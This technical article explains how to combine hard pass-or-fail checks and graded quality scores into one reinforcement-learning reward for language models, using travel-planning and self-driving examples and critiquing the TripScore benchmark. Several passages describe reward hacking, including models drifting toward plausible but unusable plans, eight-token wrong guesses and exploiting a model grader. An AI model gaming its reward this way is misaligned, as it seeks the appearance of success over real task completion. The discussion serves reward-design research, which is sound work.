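# Combining hard checks and quality scores in one reward for language models

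## What hard checks, quality scores and rewards are

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number (the reward), and training updates the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Many tasks have some requirements that an answer either meets or fails, such as valid syntax in a data file, and others that it can meet to varying degrees, such as good style. Because the method needs one number per answer, developers have to decide how to combine both kinds of requirement into a single reward. Anyone who ranks finished systems by one overall score faces the same decision.

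Suppose a user asks a travel assistant to plan a Sunday and a Monday in Lisbon for someone who likes art, using only hotels and sights from a supplied list, and to return the plan as JSON, a text format that software can read. The first of three answers describes a lovely trip, but a bracket is missing, so the booking software cannot open the file. The second is valid JSON and full of well-chosen art, but it schedules a museum visit on Monday, when the museum is closed. The third is valid JSON and the traveller could follow the plan, but it is dull, with two bus tours and a shopping centre.

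A *hard gate* is a pass-or-fail check on which further credit depends. The plan with the missing bracket fails a *format gate*, a hard gate on structure and on agreement with the supplied data. A plan with an invented hotel would fail it too. The plan with the Monday museum visit fails a *commonsense gate*, a hard gate on requirements that nobody states but everyone expects. The bus-tour plan passes both gates, and its weakness shows only in a *soft score*, a graded measure of quality, usually from 0 to 1. *TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a travel-planning benchmark from Trip.com, sorts its checks similarly. It counts opening hours and chronological order as commonsense, and a sensible density of activities and short distances between sights as soft quality.

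The split between what users state and what they take for granted became familiar through an earlier benchmark of 1,225 travel requests, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) presented in *TravelPlanner*. They list eight commonsense constraints:

- every item in the plan exists in the benchmark's database
- no key information is missing
- each day's activities lie in that day's city
- the route between cities is reasonable
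- no restaurant appears twice
- no attraction appears twice
- the means of transport do not conflict
- each stay meets the lodging's minimum number of nights

The user sets five further constraints: budget, room rules, room type, cuisine and transport. Xie and colleagues call these five "hard constraints", a name that can confuse readers because the commonsense constraints are also pass-or-fail. Both kinds can serve as hard gates, as defined above.

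Designers differ on which faults to forbid outright with a hard check and which to count in the quality score. Opening hours are not among TravelPlanner's eight commonsense rules, so a plan that visits a museum on a Monday, when it is closed, would pass. Budget is a strict limit in TravelPlanner, but in TripScore it is one of the preferences that feed the quality score. An invented hotel breaks a commonsense rule in TravelPlanner and a format rule in TripScore. These choices matter because hard checks and quality scores enter the reward differently.

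### How a reward trains a model

During training the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each sampled answer is a *rollout*. The update raises the probability of some rollouts and lowers that of others. How strongly, and in which direction, depends on the rollout's *advantage*: how far its reward lies above or below an average. A widely used way to compute it is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO takes the average over the group of rollouts for one prompt:

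$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 rollouts per question. Every token of a rollout receives the same advantage, so if a plan fails because of one museum on Monday, the update also discourages the plan for Sunday, which had nothing wrong with it.

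Suppose four rollouts answer the Lisbon request, and the reward is 1 for passing every check and 0 otherwise. If one plan passes, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. The passing plan's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433, or +1.73, and each failing plan's is −0.25 / 0.433, or −0.58. The rarer outcome always gets the larger advantage in absolute value, so if three plans pass instead, each of them gets +0.58 and the one that fails gets −1.73.

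Only differences within the group matter. Adding 100 to all four rewards leaves the advantages unchanged, because the mean rises by 100 too. If all four rewards are identical, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, whether all four plans were perfect or all four files were broken. This happens often with pass-or-fail rewards. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) give the probability that a group of $G$ rollouts will all pass or all fail as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the model's probability of passing. For a model that passes one time in ten, that is 66% for groups of four and 19% for groups of sixteen. They put the share at 44% for groups of eight on Big-Math, a set of about 215,000 mathematics problems with known solve rates.

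One practical reason to include soft scores is that they break the ties. But dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences in reward. Four valid plans with rewards of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69 get advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, which are nearly as large as those that separate a clear pass from a clear failure. If the 0.01 differences are grader noise, the model learns from that noise.

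### Four ways to combine the parts

$F$ and $C$ are the format and commonsense gates, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and $Q$ is the soft score. We also assume that the quality grader reads the raw text, so even the broken file gets a quality score.

The simplest combination is a weighted sum:

$$R = \frac{w_F F + w_C C + w_Q Q}{w_F + w_C + w_Q}$$

Dividing by the sum of the weights is called *weight-sum normalisation*. It keeps the result between 0 and 1. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to make rewards comparable across prompts whose checklists differ in length or weight. Some checklists also contain faults with negative weights. For these, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives credit for each fault avoided and divides by the sum of the absolute weights. Neither version gives any check priority over the rest. In one of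 Gunjal and colleagues' set-ups, an "essential" item weighs 1.0 and an "optional" one 0.3, so four optional items together count for more than one essential item.

Another approach starts from quality and subtracts something for each failed check:

$$R = Q - \lambda\,[(1-F) + (1-C)]$$

The design now depends on the size of the penalty, $\lambda$. A *bounded penalty* has a fixed maximum size, which the designer sets according to the range of the soft scores. If quality never exceeds 1, a deduction of slightly more than 1 puts every failure below every valid plan. Some penalties have no maximum. In *HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026), one reward for a travel planner adds credit for validity to a weighted sum of soft scores and subtracts an amount proportional to the overspend, so the deduction grows with every dollar over budget.

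A product makes the checks a precondition:

$$R = F \times C \times Q$$

One failed gate reduces the reward to zero, however high the other scores are. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess-playing language models, uses this type of gate to check legality. An illegal move gets the minimum score, and the program evaluates nothing else. Gates can also be gradual. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a factor built from a smoothed geometric mean of the bottom-line scores, which shrinks the reward sharply when any of them is close to zero. A designer can also gate a single term. This creates a *conditioned reward*, a term that counts only when another term reaches a set threshold, such as a bonus for brevity that only correct answers can get.

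The product and the sum reward partial success differently. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, compared $R + \lambda S$ with $R \times S$, where $R$ is the task reward and $S$ is a score for keeping answers short. The sum gives a shorter answer the same extra reward whether or not it solves the task, whereas in the product the gain from a higher $S$ is proportional to $R$, so brevity adds nothing when $R$ is zero. Training with the sum cut length quickly but damaged task performance at every $\lambda$ they tried, while with the product the task reward kept rising.

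The last form gives up on exchange rates altogether and ranks answers strictly:

$$(F, C, Q) \succ (F', C', Q') \quad \text{if } F > F', \text{ or } F = F' \text{ and } C > C', \text{ or } F = F',\ C = C' \text{ and } Q > Q'$$

This is a *lexicographic order*, in which a lower-priority criterion counts only between options tied on every higher one, just as the second letter of a word matters in a dictionary only when the first letters agree. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) built training algorithms that maximise the first reward, then the second among the policies that already maximise the first, and so on. GRPO, however, needs a single number, which can express a lexicographic order only under certain conditions. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) point out in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that a single number cannot express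 this order when the criteria vary continuously.

*Lexicographic gating* is related to the strict order. It gives credit for a lower-priority criterion only to outputs that pass the higher-priority ones, as the product above does. If two plans both visit the closed museum, the strict order still prefers the better-written one, but the product gives both zero.

Applied to the three Lisbon plans, with weights of 1, 1 and 2 in the weighted sum, the forms give these results:

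| Plan | F | C | Q | Weighted sum | Penalty of 0.5 | Penalty of 1.1 | Product | Strict rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken file | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 3 |
| Closed museum | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | 2 |
| Bus tours | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

### Too small a penalty, and too large

Both unusable plans score higher than the only usable one under the weighted sum and under the penalty of 0.5. In training, this is worse than a ranking mistake because each update moves the model further towards plans that read well but do not work. This is called *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

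In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics, with one reward for correctness and one for brevity. When they added the two rewards, the model scored 0.220 on pass@4, roughly the share of problems with at least one right answer in four attempts. When they rewarded brevity only in correct answers, it scored 0.581. A smaller model trained on the sum answered a remainder problem with only an eight-token guess, which was wrong.

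Plain sums do not always end this way. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) trained the R1-Zero model with an equally weighted sum of two rewards, one for correct answers and one for putting the reasoning inside the right tags. A wrong answer in the right tags could earn as much as a right answer without them, but accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition still rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. GRPO may explain this, because it compares each rollout's reward with the rest of its group. Tags are easy to learn and don't make answers less accurate, and once every rollout has them, the format reward is the same across the group and cancels out of the advantage. A reward for brevity continues to conflict with correctness, because hard problems need longer working.

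Penalties can also go wrong in ways the formula does not make obvious. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward with thirty-four components for a model that transcribes document pages. The developers penalise outputs that are too long but use only a multiplying gate for short ones, because a direct penalty for shortness can give an empty output a higher reward than one containing half the page.

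The obvious remedy is to make failure very expensive, and this has a cost too. Two quantities describe it. The *quality band* is the range of rewards open to outputs that pass every gate, and the *reward gap* is the distance between a failing output's reward and the average reward of passing ones. Suppose three plans pass with quality scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and a fourth fails:

| Reward for the failing plan | Reward gap | Advantages of the valid plans | Advantage of the failing plan |
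|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | +1.12, +0.52, −0.07 | −1.57 |
| −1 | 1.7 | +0.83, +0.57, +0.30 | −1.70 |
| −10 | 10.7 | +0.62, +0.58, +0.53 | −1.73 |

When a failure earns −10, the best and weakest valid plans end up 0.09 apart, compared with 1.20 when a failure earns 0. The model still learns to avoid failures, but it learns almost nothing about which valid plans are better. Giving failures 0 has a drawback too, because the weakest valid plan then falls just below the group average and the update slightly discourages a plan that works.

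An oversized penalty does the most damage while failures are common. When every rollout in a group passes, no penalty applies and the quality scores alone determine the advantages. A model that fails one time in a hundred will therefore learn quality from most of its groups under almost any penalty, but a model that fails half the time will rarely produce a group without failures.

### Training a model and comparing systems

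The same formula behaves differently when it is used to compare finished systems. A benchmark score is usually an average over many tasks, without a group mean subtracted, so the absolute size of a penalty directly affects the result. For example, one planner might pass the hard checks on 95% of requests, with an average quality of 0.9 on those, while a rival always passes with a quality of 0.5. If a failure scores 0, the first planner wins by 0.855 to 0.5. If a failure scores −10, it loses by 0.355 to 0.5. Neither penalty is the correct one, because the choice depends on how many good trips are considered worth one ruined trip. Readers who see only the final averages can't tell which penalty was chosen.

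Reporting separate figures avoids this problem. Xie and colleagues report the share of individual constraints that plans satisfy (the micro pass rate), the share of plans that satisfy all constraints of one kind (the macro pass rate), and the share that satisfy every constraint (the final pass rate). A plan that meets seven of the eight commonsense constraints counts towards the micro pass rate but not the other two. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for auditing the decisions of AI agents, allows a combined score only if it is reported with its components and the list of failed gates. It advises against training directly on the combined score, and recommends applying the hard gates first and then optimising the remaining score.

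Flaws in a score matter more in training than in evaluation. If a score overrates one odd plan in a thousand, the benchmark average hardly changes, but repeated updates can train the model to produce such plans regularly. Qu and colleagues use TripScore for both evaluation and training. The full evaluator includes ratings by a language model, but the training reward keeps only the parts that fixed rules can compute, because a model in training might learn to exploit the language model's ratings.

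## Ranked driving rules: when one number can express a strict order

Traffic rules often conflict, and in many cases people broadly agree on which one matters more. For example, a driver may have to cross a solid line to avoid hitting a car that stops suddenly in the lane ahead. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars, wrote down such priorities for its vehicles in a *rulebook*, which is a set of rules with an order of importance.

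Each rule in a rulebook measures how badly an outcome breaks it, with zero for full compliance. A speed rule might count the time spent above 45 km/h, and a rule against harm might measure the kinetic energy a crash transfers to human bodies. Censi and colleagues don't rule out any outcome, because sometimes every option is bad and the car still has to take one. Multiplying the whole reward by a pass-or-fail collision check would make it zero for a crash at either 10 km/h or 50 km/h, so braking would not raise the reward once a crash was certain.

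The order can be incomplete, so designers may leave lane keeping and distance from obstacles unranked and rank them later for each country. They can also merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum. When the rules form a single line from most to least important, the rulebook ranks outcomes lexicographically. With "do not collide" above "do not cross the double line", the car crosses the line to avoid a collision. Other rankings are easier to dispute. In one example, avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault ranks above avoiding other collisions, so the car hits an obstacle in its own lane rather than swerve into an oncoming vehicle.

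### A reward that preserves the ranking

Planning directly from a ranked list can take a lot of computation. With $N$ rules there are $2^N$ combinations of kept and broken rules, and in the worst case the planner has to solve an optimisation problem for each. Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, replaced the list with a single reward that is always higher for a trajectory with a better combination. They number the rules from the most important down and give each a *robustness* value $\rho_i$. It is negative when the trajectory breaks rule $i$, zero or positive when it satisfies the rule, and further from zero the wider the margin. The reward is

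$$R(\rho) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a^{N-i+1}\,\text{step}(\rho_i) + \frac{1}{N}\rho_i\right)$$

where step is 0 for negative numbers and 1 otherwise. Each satisfied rule earns a fixed amount, which grows by a factor of $a$ with every step up in priority. The $\rho_i/N$ terms add up to the average robustness, which separates trajectories that satisfy the same rules. Veer and colleagues prove that this reward preserves the ranking if $a$ is greater than 2 and every $\rho_i$ lies between $-a/2$ and $a/2$.

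Three example rules, in order of priority, are to avoid collisions, stay on the road and keep the ride comfortable. With $a = 2.01$, the value used in the paper's simulations, their weights are 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01, and the average robustness adds or subtracts at most about 1.

| Rank | Rules satisfied | Sum of weights | Possible rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three | 14.17 | 14.17 to 15.18 |
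| 2 | Collision, road | 12.16 | 11.83 to 12.83 |
| 3 | Collision, comfort | 10.13 | 9.80 to 10.80 |
| 4 | Collision only | 8.12 | 7.45 to 8.46 |
| 5 | Road, comfort | 6.05 | 5.72 to 6.72 |
| 6 | Road only | 4.04 | 3.37 to 4.38 |
| 7 | Comfort only | 2.01 | 1.34 to 2.35 |
| 8 | None | 0 | −1.01 to 0 |

The ranges never overlap, and ranks 4 and 5 come closest to doing so. A car that barely misses the other vehicle, ends up far off the road and shakes its passengers badly gets 7.45. A car that barely clips the other vehicle but otherwise drives perfectly gets 6.72.

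To prove this, suppose trajectories A and B agree on the most important rules and first differ at rule $k$, which A satisfies and B breaks. A gets $a^{N-k+1}$ for that rule. Even if B satisfies every lower rule and A satisfies none, B's weights for those rules total at least $a$ less than this, because $a$ is greater than 2. The difference in average robustness can offset less than $a$ of that gap, because each average stays between $-a/2$ and $a/2$ and rule $k$ itself counts in A's favour, so A has the higher total reward.

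In simulation, Veer and colleagues' planner scored 7,776 candidate trajectories, refined the best one, and repeated this about seven to ten times a second. When a stopped car blocked the road, the planner steered into the next lane if there was a gap and onto the shoulder if there wasn't. At low enough speeds, it stopped instead. The same settings worked in every scene.

The refinement step needs a smooth reward, so it replaces each step function with a steep S-shaped curve, which weakens the guarantee near the boundary. With the steepness Veer and colleagues use to illustrate the curve, a trajectory that avoids a collision with a robustness of 0.01 earns 57% of the collision weight, or 4.66. A trajectory that clearly crashes but satisfies the other two rules earns 6.05 from their weights.

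### How large each weight has to be

The same reasoning works for any list of pass-or-fail gates with a soft score at the bottom. Let the gates have weights $w_1, \dots, w_N$, from most to least important, and let $\Delta$ be the range of the weighted soft score, its highest possible value minus its lowest. The hardest test for gate $i$ compares an output that passes it, fails every lower gate and has the worst possible quality with an output that fails gate $i$ and does everything below it perfectly. The output that passes gate $i$ comes out ahead only if

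$$w_i > w_{i+1} + \dots + w_N + \Delta$$

The sum therefore ranks outputs lexicographically if each gate's weight exceeds the total range of all the terms below it. If every combination of results can occur, this condition is also necessary.

The weights of 1, 1 and 2 in the Lisbon example broke this condition, because quality could contribute up to 2 and each gate only 1. Weights of 2.2 for format, 1.1 for commonsense and 1 for quality satisfy it. The bus tours then score 3.5, the closed museum 3.1 and the broken file 1.9, which matches the strict order. Weight-sum normalisation would not change the order, since it divides all three scores by the same number.

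The required weights roughly double with every gate. If quality runs from 0 to 1, the lowest gate needs a weight above 1, the next above 2, and the next above 4. With ten gates, the top weight must exceed 512, and quality covers less than a thousandth of the reward's total range.

Often designers only need every valid output to score above every invalid one, and a bounded penalty like the 1.1 in the Lisbon example is enough for that, however many gates there are. The doubling weights also rank the failures among themselves, which is useful mainly early in training, when most outputs fail and the model can still learn that a readable file with a bad plan is better than an unreadable one.

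All of this assumes that the soft score has limits. Suppose a planner used unscaled robustness values, and a trajectory scored −1 for crashing, 0 for only just staying on the road, and 40 for comfort. Its reward would be 6.05 + (−1 + 0 + 40)/3, or 19.05, more than the 15.18 that perfect driving can earn within the limits. A larger collision weight would not fix this, because a high enough comfort score can outweigh any fixed weight. A travel reward that added a little for each sight in the plan would have the same flaw, since a long enough list could make up for a broken file.

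Veer and colleagues prevent this by dividing each raw robustness value by a constant and applying the tanh function, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. This keeps the raw values in order but nearly removes the differences between high values. If the constant is 1, for example, raw values of 2 and 4 become 0.96 and 0.999. The constant therefore has to suit the usual spread of the scores, though they found it needed little tuning.

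### When both scores are continuous

The weight condition depends on the clear gap a gate leaves between pass and fail. If safety is also a graded score from 0 to 1, and quality only breaks exact ties in safety, no function that gives each output one real number can represent the order. The economist Gérard Debreu published the argument for this in 1954, and Banerjee (2018) extends it to a wider class of orders in *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences*.

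Assume that such a function $u(x, y)$ exists, with $x$ for safety and $y$ for quality. At any safety level $x$, full quality beats zero quality, so $u(x, 0)$ and $u(x, 1)$ are the lower and upper ends of an interval. At any higher level $x'$, even zero quality beats full quality at $x$, so the interval for $x'$ lies entirely above the interval for $x$. Every safety level between 0 and 1 therefore has its own separate interval, and each interval contains a fraction that lies in none of the others. This would give every real number between 0 and 1 its own fraction, which is impossible because fractions can be put in a numbered list and those real numbers cannot, so the function cannot exist.

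This rules out every real-valued formula, however complicated. *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings* (Rizza, 2015) shows that $x + \varepsilon y$ would work if $\varepsilon$ could be an infinitesimal, a positive quantity smaller than every positive real number. Computers store scores with finite precision, so in practice a real-valued formula can work if the safety weight is large enough for one step in safety to outweigh the whole quality range. If safety comes in steps of 0.01, the safety weight must be more than 100 times the quality weight. With steps of 0.0001, it must be more than 10,000 times. Few designers would want the result anyway, because a safety difference of 0.0001, which may be noise, would override any difference in quality. Exact ties in safety are rare, so quality would hardly ever count.

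Capping the first criterion at a threshold creates ties that a second criterion can break. In *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998) studied problems in which several solutions are equally good by one criterion and a second criterion picks among them. Their example is a hungry donkey halfway between two plates of food. If it walks to one plate, someone may steal the other. It can't bear to lose either, so it stays where it is and starves. Gábor and colleagues count food only up to the amount the donkey needs to survive. All behaviours that keep it alive then tie on food, and the number of stolen plates decides between them.

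Below the cut-off, the amount of food still varies continuously, so Debreu's argument still applies. Gábor and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing pairs of numbers directly. A designer who needs a single number can turn the threshold into a pass-or-fail gate (enough food or not), which makes the weight condition apply again.

Skalse and colleagues also keep the rewards separate, as do some later methods for language models. One of their algorithms estimates a long-term value for each reward. In each situation, it keeps the actions whose value on the top-priority reward is within a small tolerance $\tau$ of the best, then chooses among them by the next reward. Without the tolerance, small errors in the estimates would break nearly every tie. The algorithm can lose up to $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ on the top-priority reward, where the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count.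 For $\tau = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is 1. The algorithm is guaranteed to find the exact lexicographic optimum only if $\tau$ is smaller than the smallest difference between any two action values, which designers usually cannot know in advance.

Experimental results are mixed. Skalse and colleagues tested their methods and several rivals on a simulated intersection with dense traffic, where avoiding collisions had priority over reaching the destination. All the methods crashed about as often as a car acting at random, but they got better at reaching the destination. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, point to practical problems with earlier methods, including failure to reach the goal. They also note that those methods lacked guarantees because the Bellman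 equation, which lets most algorithms compute long-term values one step at a time, does not apply to them.

### Why ranking outputs correctly is not enough

Even if the weights satisfy the condition, so that every valid travel plan gets a higher reward than every invalid one, training can make the model produce invalid plans more often. Training adjusts the model's *policy*, the probabilities with which it produces each possible output, to raise the expected reward. This reward is an average, so it can rise despite a few more failures if the remaining plans improve enough. Veer and colleagues' planner avoids this problem because it picks one trajectory at a time and they assume it knows how the other vehicles will move.

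Let $f$ be the share of outputs that fail, $q$ the average reward of those that pass, and $g$ the reward gap. A failing output then gets $q - g$, and the expected reward is

$$(1-f)\,q + f\,(q-g) = q - fg$$

Now suppose a change in the policy raises the average quality of passing outputs by $d$ and the failure rate by $\Delta f$, while the reward for a failure stays the same. The gap grows to $g + d$, and the new expected reward is $q + d - (f + \Delta f)(g + d)$. Setting this equal to the old one gives the break-even point:

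$$\Delta f = \frac{(1-f)\,d}{g+d} \approx \frac{d}{g}$$

A quality gain of $d$ offsets roughly $d/g$ more failures. This approximation is good when failures are rare and the quality gain is small compared with the gap $g$.

Take a model that fails 2% of the time and whose valid plans have an average quality of 0.7. Training finds a change that raises this average to 0.77:

| Reward for a failing plan | Reward gap | Extra failures that the gain can pay for |
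|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 8.9 percentage points |
| −1 | 1.7 | 3.9 percentage points |
| −10 | 10.7 | 0.64 percentage points |
| −100 | 100.7 | 0.07 percentage points |

All four rewards rank failing plans below every valid plan with a quality above zero. Yet if a failure earns 0, the failure rate can rise from 2% to almost 11% before the expected reward falls. If a failure earns −100, the rate can rise only to 2.07%.

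With a larger penalty, it takes a larger gain to justify the trade, but no finite penalty rules it out. Shakerinava and colleagues express the stricter attitude as an axiom called "Safety First", under which any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, makes an option worse than every safe one. This conflicts with the continuity assumption of ordinary expected utility, the theory that ranks gambles by the average of a single number. Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be an excellent plan, B a dull one and C a disaster. Under Safety First, a gamble with any chance of C is worse than B. Without that chance it is just A, which is better than B, so no gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Hausner proved in 1954 that if we drop continuity but keep the other axioms, expected utility still works,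 except that each option gets a list of numbers, compared lexicographically.

Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a similar conclusion for reinforcement learning in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. A single reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several rewards only if a weighted sum of those rewards gives the same ranking. No weighted sum reproduces a lexicographic ranking, except in degenerate cases, such as when the lower-priority reward always ranks policies the same way as the higher-priority one.

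These results concern the ranking of all policies. Skalse and Abate argue that training rarely finds the best policy for complex tasks, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. They note that any policy that always acts the same way in the same situation can be made optimal by some reward. In the travel case, the highest-scoring plan for each request is valid whenever the weight condition holds and a valid plan exists, so a model that always found that plan would never fail. Real models don't always find it. One update affects the answers to many requests, and a change that makes plans more ambitious everywhere may also send a few more travellers to closed museums.

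It is less clear that designers should want a strict ranking of policies. Such a ranking would place a model that fails 1.999% of the time above one that fails 2%, even if the first wrote only dull plans and the second only excellent ones. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that cannot be traded against each other, and that such cases may be less common in practice. A travel company would probably trade some failures for quality, and the formula can turn its acceptable exchange rate into a penalty. If the company would accept at most one extra failure in a hundred for a quality gain of 0.1, it needs a reward gap of about 10, or about 100 if it would accept at most one in a thousand.

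This is the best argument for large penalties. A deduction just big enough to rank outputs correctly protects the gate only weakly during training. Under GRPO, however, a gap of 10 or 100 still leaves quality little influence in any group that contains a failure.

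## TripScore: penalties for failed checks plus weighted quality scores

Trip.com uses TripScore to rank travel planners and to train the one that now serves its users. A plan that fails the format gate scores −3, a plan that passes it but fails the commonsense gate scores 0, and a plan that passes both scores at least 2. For most of the benchmark's requests, plans that pass both gates can differ by at most 1.1, while a plan that fails the format gate scores at least 5 below any of them.

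Qu and colleagues built the benchmark from the logs of a trip-planning web application. Of more than 300,000 requests in one month, 39.3% gave only destinations and a number of days, 38.3% were free text, and 22.4% included preferences selected from a checklist. The benchmark has 4,593 minimal requests, to which they added preferences from a fixed list, and 277 free-text requests, such as one for a trip planned around a business meeting. Each planner receives the available flights, hotels and attractions with the request, so the benchmark tests planning but not search.

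### The formula

The reward adds two weighted quality scores to two gate scores:

$$R = w_4\,\bar S_{\text{pref}} + w_3\,\bar S_{\text{soft}} + S_{\text{com}} + S_{\text{form}}$$

Here $\bar S_{\text{soft}}$ measures general quality and $\bar S_{\text{pref}}$ measures fit with the user's wishes, both from 0 to 1. The weight $w_3$ is 1 throughout, while $w_4$ is 0.1 for minimal requests and 1.4 for free-form ones.

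| Outcome | $S_{\text{form}}$ | $S_{\text{com}}$ | Quality terms | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails format | −3 | 0 | Not counted | −3 |
| Passes format, fails commonsense | 1 | −1 | Not counted | 0 |
| Passes both, minimal request | 1 | 1 | 0 to 1.1 | 2 to 3.1 |
| Passes both, free-form request | 1 | 1 | 0 to 2.4 | 2 to 4.4 |

A single broken rule fails a gate, so one wrong departure time gets the same penalty as an unreadable file. The prompt also allows models to add attractions from outside the supplied list, but the format rule counts any such attraction as a hallucination. If the checker enforces that rule as written, a model that follows the prompt can receive −3.

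This is lexicographic gating. TripScore discards a failing plan's quality scores, whereas the Lisbon example kept them and subtracted a penalty of 1.1. Almost any penalty would therefore rank failing plans below usable ones in TripScore. For example, rewards of 1.6 for a format failure and 1.8 for a commonsense failure would produce the same order as −3 and 0.

Qu and colleagues said in the paper's first version (October 2025) that they kept the penalties small to avoid "hard-penalty dominance and score compression", meaning that failures would obscure differences in quality. Whether −3 is small enough depends on how far apart the quality scores are.

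### How the quality weights work

The soft score combines seven criteria whose weights add up to 2.8. Weight-sum normalisation divides each weight by this total to give that criterion's share of the score.

| Criterion | What lowers it | Weight | Share of soft score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule density | Days with under 4 or over 10 hours of activities | 0.7 | 25% |
| Location clustering | Long trips between consecutive activities | 0.7 | 25% |
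| Hotel consistency | Needless hotel changes within a city | 0.5 | 18% |
| Daytime use | Days with nothing planned in the daytime | 0.4 | 14% |
| Unique attractions | Repeat visits | 0.2 | 7% |
| Attraction diversity | Too many similar sights | 0.2 | 7% |
| Iconic landmarks | Missing famous sights | 0.1 | 4% |

A language model rates diversity and landmarks from 1 to 5, and fixed rules compute the rest. Suppose a four-day trip with twelve sights passes both gates. One day has 11 hours of activities, so schedule density is 0.75. The traveller changes hotels needlessly on one of three nights, for a hotel score of 0.67. Three of the trips between sights count as long, so clustering is 1 − 3/12, or 0.75. Both ratings are 4 out of 5, which also becomes 0.75, and the other scores are 1. The soft score is

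$$\frac{0.7(0.75) + 0.7(0.75) + 0.5(0.67) + 0.4(1) + 0.2(1) + 0.2(0.75) + 0.1(0.75)}{2.8} = 0.79$$

With a preference score of 0.7, the reward is 2 + 0.79 + 0.07, or 2.86. Shortening the overlong day would raise the soft score by a quarter of 0.25, or about 0.06. Most improvements to a usable plan raise the reward by similar amounts.

The location score rewards a sensible order of visits but fails to reward a compact choice of sights. It counts a trip between two sights as long if the distance is among the top 20% of all distances in the same plan, so the score would stay the same if every distance grew tenfold.

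For minimal requests, the preference score gives budget, pacing and physical effort a weight of 0.6 each and attraction type 0.2, for a total of 2. Multiplying it by $w_4 = 0.1$ leaves preferences with little effect on the overall score. Ignoring the traveller's budget on every night lowers the overall score by 0.03, while one needless hotel change on a three-night trip lowers it by 0.06. For free-form requests, preferences matter more. A language model rates how well the plan meets the request on a five-point scale, and each point adds 0.28, more than a perfect schedule does.

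### What the experts could calibrate

Qu and colleagues learned these weights from the judgments of 203 professional travel planners. They had three models write plans for 3,000 requests, discarded every plan that failed a gate, and were left with 1,468 pairs. Three experts judged each pair, choosing the better plan or rejecting both. On average, two experts agreed on 71.69% of pairs, and all three agreed on 59.00%.

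A grid search then tried combinations of 13 weights from short lists of candidate values and kept the combination that agreed most often with the expert majority. The resulting score agreed with the majority on 60.29% of pairs (95% confidence interval: 53% to 67%), compared with about 50% for guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well when it compared the two plans directly, at 60.09%. TripScore is easier to use in training because it scores each plan separately with visible weights.

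Qu and colleagues adjust the 60.29% for disagreement among the experts and conclude that TripScore reaches 82.1% of the human ceiling. The adjustment is probably too generous, because the labels are majority votes, which contain less noise than the single-expert opinions its formula assumes.

The search also set $w_4$ to the lowest value it tried, 0.1, for minimal requests and to the highest, 1.4, for free-form requests. Qu and colleagues report that values below 0.1, such as 0.05, brought no significant improvement.

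The experts' judgments contain no information about the penalties. Both plans in every pair had passed both gates, so both rewards include the same 2 points, and these cancel in the comparison:

$$R_1 - R_2 = w_3(\bar S_{\text{soft},1} - \bar S_{\text{soft},2}) + w_4(\bar S_{\text{pref},1} - \bar S_{\text{pref},2})$$

Neither −3 nor −1 appears in this difference, so the agreement would still be 60.29% with a format penalty of −300. The experts never had to say how many dull trips they would accept to avoid one with an invented hotel, so Qu and colleagues chose that trade-off themselves.

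The paper's sensitivity test does not help either. It multiplies both $w_3$ and $w_4$ by the same factor (0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2), which scales every difference between two passing plans equally. The better plan stays better, so the agreement cannot change. The reported agreement does vary by almost three percentage points, but this must come from something else, such as the other weight changes in the same test. The first version of the paper said it would test the penalty constants and concluded that they did not dominate, but the test never varied them.

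Doubling both weights would widen the quality band from 1.1 to 2.2 for minimal requests, so quality would count for more relative to failures in both training and benchmark averages. Measuring agreement on passing plans cannot reveal this effect.

### What the average reward measures

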